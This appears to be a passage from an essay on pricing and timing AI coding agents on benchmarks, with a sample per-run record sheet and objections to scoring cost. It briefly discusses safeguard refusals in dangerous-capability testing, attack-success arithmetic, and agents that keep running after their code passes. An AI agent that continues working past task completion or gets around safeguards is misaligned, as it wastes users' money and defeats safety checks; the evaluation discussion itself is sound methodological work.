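$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b=1}^{3}\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}\frac{c_{bi1}+c_{bi2}+c_{bi3}}{3}$$

Suppose an agent spends $2 on a typical FrontierCode task, $10 on a terminal task and $0.60 on a question. Its published cost is the average of the three, $4.20 per task, more than twice what a team that only changes code would pay.

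To price an attempt, Artificial Analysis starts from the token counts that the model's provider reports and applies the provider's prices, including any charge for writing to the cache. For the share of input that comes from the cache, it uses the model's typical share in live measurements rather than the share during the test. If the agent writes all uncached input to the cache, a million input tokens at Opus 5.5's prices cost $0.68 when 90% come from the cache and $1.64 when 70% do.

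Using a typical rate removes the effect of a good or bad day on the provider's servers, but it could also hide real differences between harnesses. A harness that keeps changing the start of its conversation gets little use from the cache, so its customers pay more. If the evaluator prices that harness's tokens at the model's usual rate, the harness will look cheaper than it is.

The index leaves an attempt out of an average if the relevant data are missing. That is better than counting it as zero, but the average will be too low if crashed attempts are the most likely to have missing logs.

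Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports time per task as how long the agent's process was running, excluding environment startup and grading. This is shorter than a customer would wait for delivery, since somebody still has to check the work. The leaderboard also says its costs are not meant to cover infrastructure, engineering or supervision, or to reflect what subscribers pay.

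Dividing the cost by the index doesn't give the price of one correct solution, because the index isn't a pass rate. In the FrontierCode part, a patch that clears every blocker earns between 70% and 100%. An agent that passes 60% of the tasks and averages 85% on those would score 51%. Dividing by that score instead of the pass rate would overstate the cost per acceptable patch by 18%.

Readers should also cite the version number with any figure they quote, because the index has had eight versions since May 2026, and its current way of pricing cached tokens began only in November.

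### Which part of the system is responsible

Even a more complete total would not identify the cause of a failure. Gorinova and colleagues argue that developers can detect a failure from one end-to-end score but cannot tell whether the model, the instructions, the tools or the tests caused it. They compare this to ordinary software testing, where an integration test checks the whole program and unit tests help locate the fault.

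As evidence, they cite nine Terminal-Bench entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6. The scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. This 22-point range is far wider than the largest average gap in Liu and Han's controlled comparison, which was 1.5 points. But different developers made the Terminal-Bench harnesses, and the entries may differ in effort settings or in how much they were tuned for the benchmark, so the range is fairly weak evidence that changing the harness alone would move a score that much.

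An average cost of $3 per task could come from long instructions, repeated test failures or an agent that keeps working after finishing the task, and each needs a different fix. Gorinova and colleagues propose that leaderboards require the harness version, a record of the environment and at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. Artificial Analysis already does some of this by running two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in several harnesses.

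Testing every component separately would be expensive. Gorinova and colleagues reply that misattributing improvements costs more, though they give no figures for either. They add that even one measurement of a component would help. Such a measurement would be more useful to the people who build an agent, who need to know which components account for its cost, than to a customer, who can choose a finished product by its total cost and results.

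### A record sheet for one run

Most of the missing information could fit on one page per run. The entries below describe an invented task and use Opus 5.5's list prices.

| What to record | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Task | Customers who switch currency lose their discount; code fixed at a named version |
| Acceptance rule | All 14 hidden tests pass and a maintainer agrees to merge |
| Model and settings | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort; no other model took over |
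| Harness | Name, version, tools and full instructions |
| Limits | Two hours, four processors, 8 GB of memory, no internet; agents told the time limit |
| Tokens | 50,000 uncached input; 200,000 written to cache; 4,000,000 read from cache; 40,000 output |
| Price list | Anthropic, December 2026: $4, $5, $0.20 and $20 per million, in the same order |
| Token bill | $2.80, including $0.30 for messages between agents |
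| Elapsed time | 24 minutes: 16 for model calls, 7 for tests, 1 waiting for the other agent |
| Standardised time | 12 minutes |
| Parallel agents | Two |
| Human time | 6 minutes to write the task, 2 to answer a question, 12 to review |
| Reruns | Two more runs with nothing changed |
| Later outcome | Whether the change is still in place after 30 days |

Several of these entries prevent specific mistakes. The harness needs a version number because a new release can work differently. SWE-bench warns that results from the first and second major versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, since the second passes commands to the computer differently. The model entry includes confirmation that no other model took over, because some products switch to another model after a safety refusal, and both models then contribute to the bill and the result.

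Standardised time is how long the job would take at a fixed speed. Here, the main agent wrote 30,000 of the 40,000 output tokens, which would take five minutes at a reference speed of 100 tokens per second, and the tests add seven minutes. Including the second agent's tokens would overstate the time, since the two agents worked simultaneously. Fan and colleagues' regression is a more careful version of the same idea.

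The last row comes from Gorinova and colleagues' distinction between quick signals, such as tests, and slow ones, such as incidents and reverted changes. The slow signals are closer to what a customer cares about. Leaderboard maintainers can't wait a month before publishing results, but a company that tests agents on its own code can fill in the row later.

Suppose the three runs went as follows:

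| Run | Result | Token bill | Elapsed time | Human time during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | $2.80 | 24 min | 14 min |
| 2 | Passed the tests, rejected in review | $6.20 | 47 min | 19 min |
| 3 | Accepted | $3.00 | 25 min | 12 min |

A leaderboard that graded by tests alone would show a pass rate of 100%, $4.00 per attempt and 32 minutes. The full record shows that one of the three changes was unusable and accounted for 52% of token spending. Each accepted change cost $6.00 in tokens and took 22.5 minutes of human time, plus 6 minutes to write the task. With the developer's time at $60 an hour, the total is $34.50 per accepted change, 83% of it for human time.

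Three runs are too few to estimate the chance of acceptance, because two successes out of three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. An evaluator would need many tasks, each with its own sheet, to compare this system with another.

### Objections to scoring cost

Prices change quickly, so a published cost may soon mislead. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), like Epoch AI, estimate that the price of a given ability falls about five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, performance that costs $1.29 per task with Opus 5 would cost 13 to 26 cents a year later. Publishing token counts with a dated price list would partly solve this problem. If the price of output halved, readers could calculate that the first run in the example would cost $2.40. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* already lets readers enter new token prices and see the effect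 on its leaderboard.

Recalculating a cost figure can't account for a new model that does the same job with fewer tokens, so the figure is only useful for choosing between systems on sale now. That is a reason to date it and repeat the test. Pass rates need the same treatment because new models quickly overtake them too.

Elapsed time is harder to defend, because it depends on how busy the provider's servers are. GLM 5.3 Flash took 64 minutes per task in Vals AI's test and GPT-5.6 Luna took under four, yet both used about 0.8 million tokens. Some of the gap may come from how those tokens divide between input and output, but slow servers more likely explain a 19-fold difference. Another provider might run the same model much faster. But a customer using that service at that time would have waited about an hour per task and saved two cents compared with using Luna. Recording both elapsed and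 standardised time lets readers separate the speed of the service from the amount of work the agent did. Running the test at several times of day would also show how much server load affects the result.

Evaluators testing the limits of a model's abilities, especially dangerous ones such as hacking, have good reason to ignore cost at first, because a tight budget could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose an agent succeeds at an attack 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50. Each success would cost $2,500 on average, which would make the agent a poor product. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker with $5,000 could make 100 attempts and have an 87% chance of at least one success.

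Such tests need generous limits and should record spending without deducting points for it, because the amount at which an attack becomes likely shows who could afford to carry one out. They also have to treat refusals differently. Artificial Analysis gives a blocked attempt zero, which is right for a customer who got no work done but would understate what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

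Scoring cost also risks rewarding agents for skipping checks. Dan and colleagues found that running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving a task, for all three models they examined. They controlled for the harness, programming language and run length, but agents that test at the end may differ in other ways.

If the effect is causal, cost-of-pass could penalise a useful check. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at $3.00 per attempt. A final round of testing adds $0.30 and doubles its odds of success from 9:1 to 18:1, raising its success rate to 94.7%. Its cost-of-pass worsens from $3.33 to $3.48, yet the testing costs only $6.33 for each failure it prevents, about the price of six minutes of a developer's time. This objection is sound against ranking agents by cost-of-pass alone. It is much weaker against a measure that includes a charge for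 each failure, because any realistic charge would make the final tests worthwhile.

Not all extra work is useful checking, either. In the same study, 78 of Gemini's runs reached the 50-minute limit, and in 65 of them the agent hadn't stopped even though its code already passed.

Buyers value time differently, and Vals AI's results show how much this matters. Opus 5 solved four more tasks in 500 than GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost 14 cents more per task and took about six and a half minutes longer. Each additional solution costs $17.50 if the work runs overnight, but about $840 if a developer on $60 an hour waits for the results. The four-task lead could also be luck. A leaderboard can serve both kinds of buyer by publishing the quantities used and letting readers enter their own prices, as Princeton HAL does for tokens.

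Benchmark builders already pay for a lot of human work, which weakens the remaining objection that human minutes are too expensive to collect. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours reviewing and repairing tasks, enough time for about 2,400 ten-minute code reviews. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total. That work was done once, whereas every new agent needs new reviews. A random sample of its attempts would be enough, however. Reviewing 50 attempts for ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours and costs $500 at $60 an hour. If review times typically vary by about ten minutes, that sample gives the average to within three minutes. Running an agent on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 costs about $1,900 in tokens at $2.90 per task, so measuring review time would add roughly a quarter to that cost.
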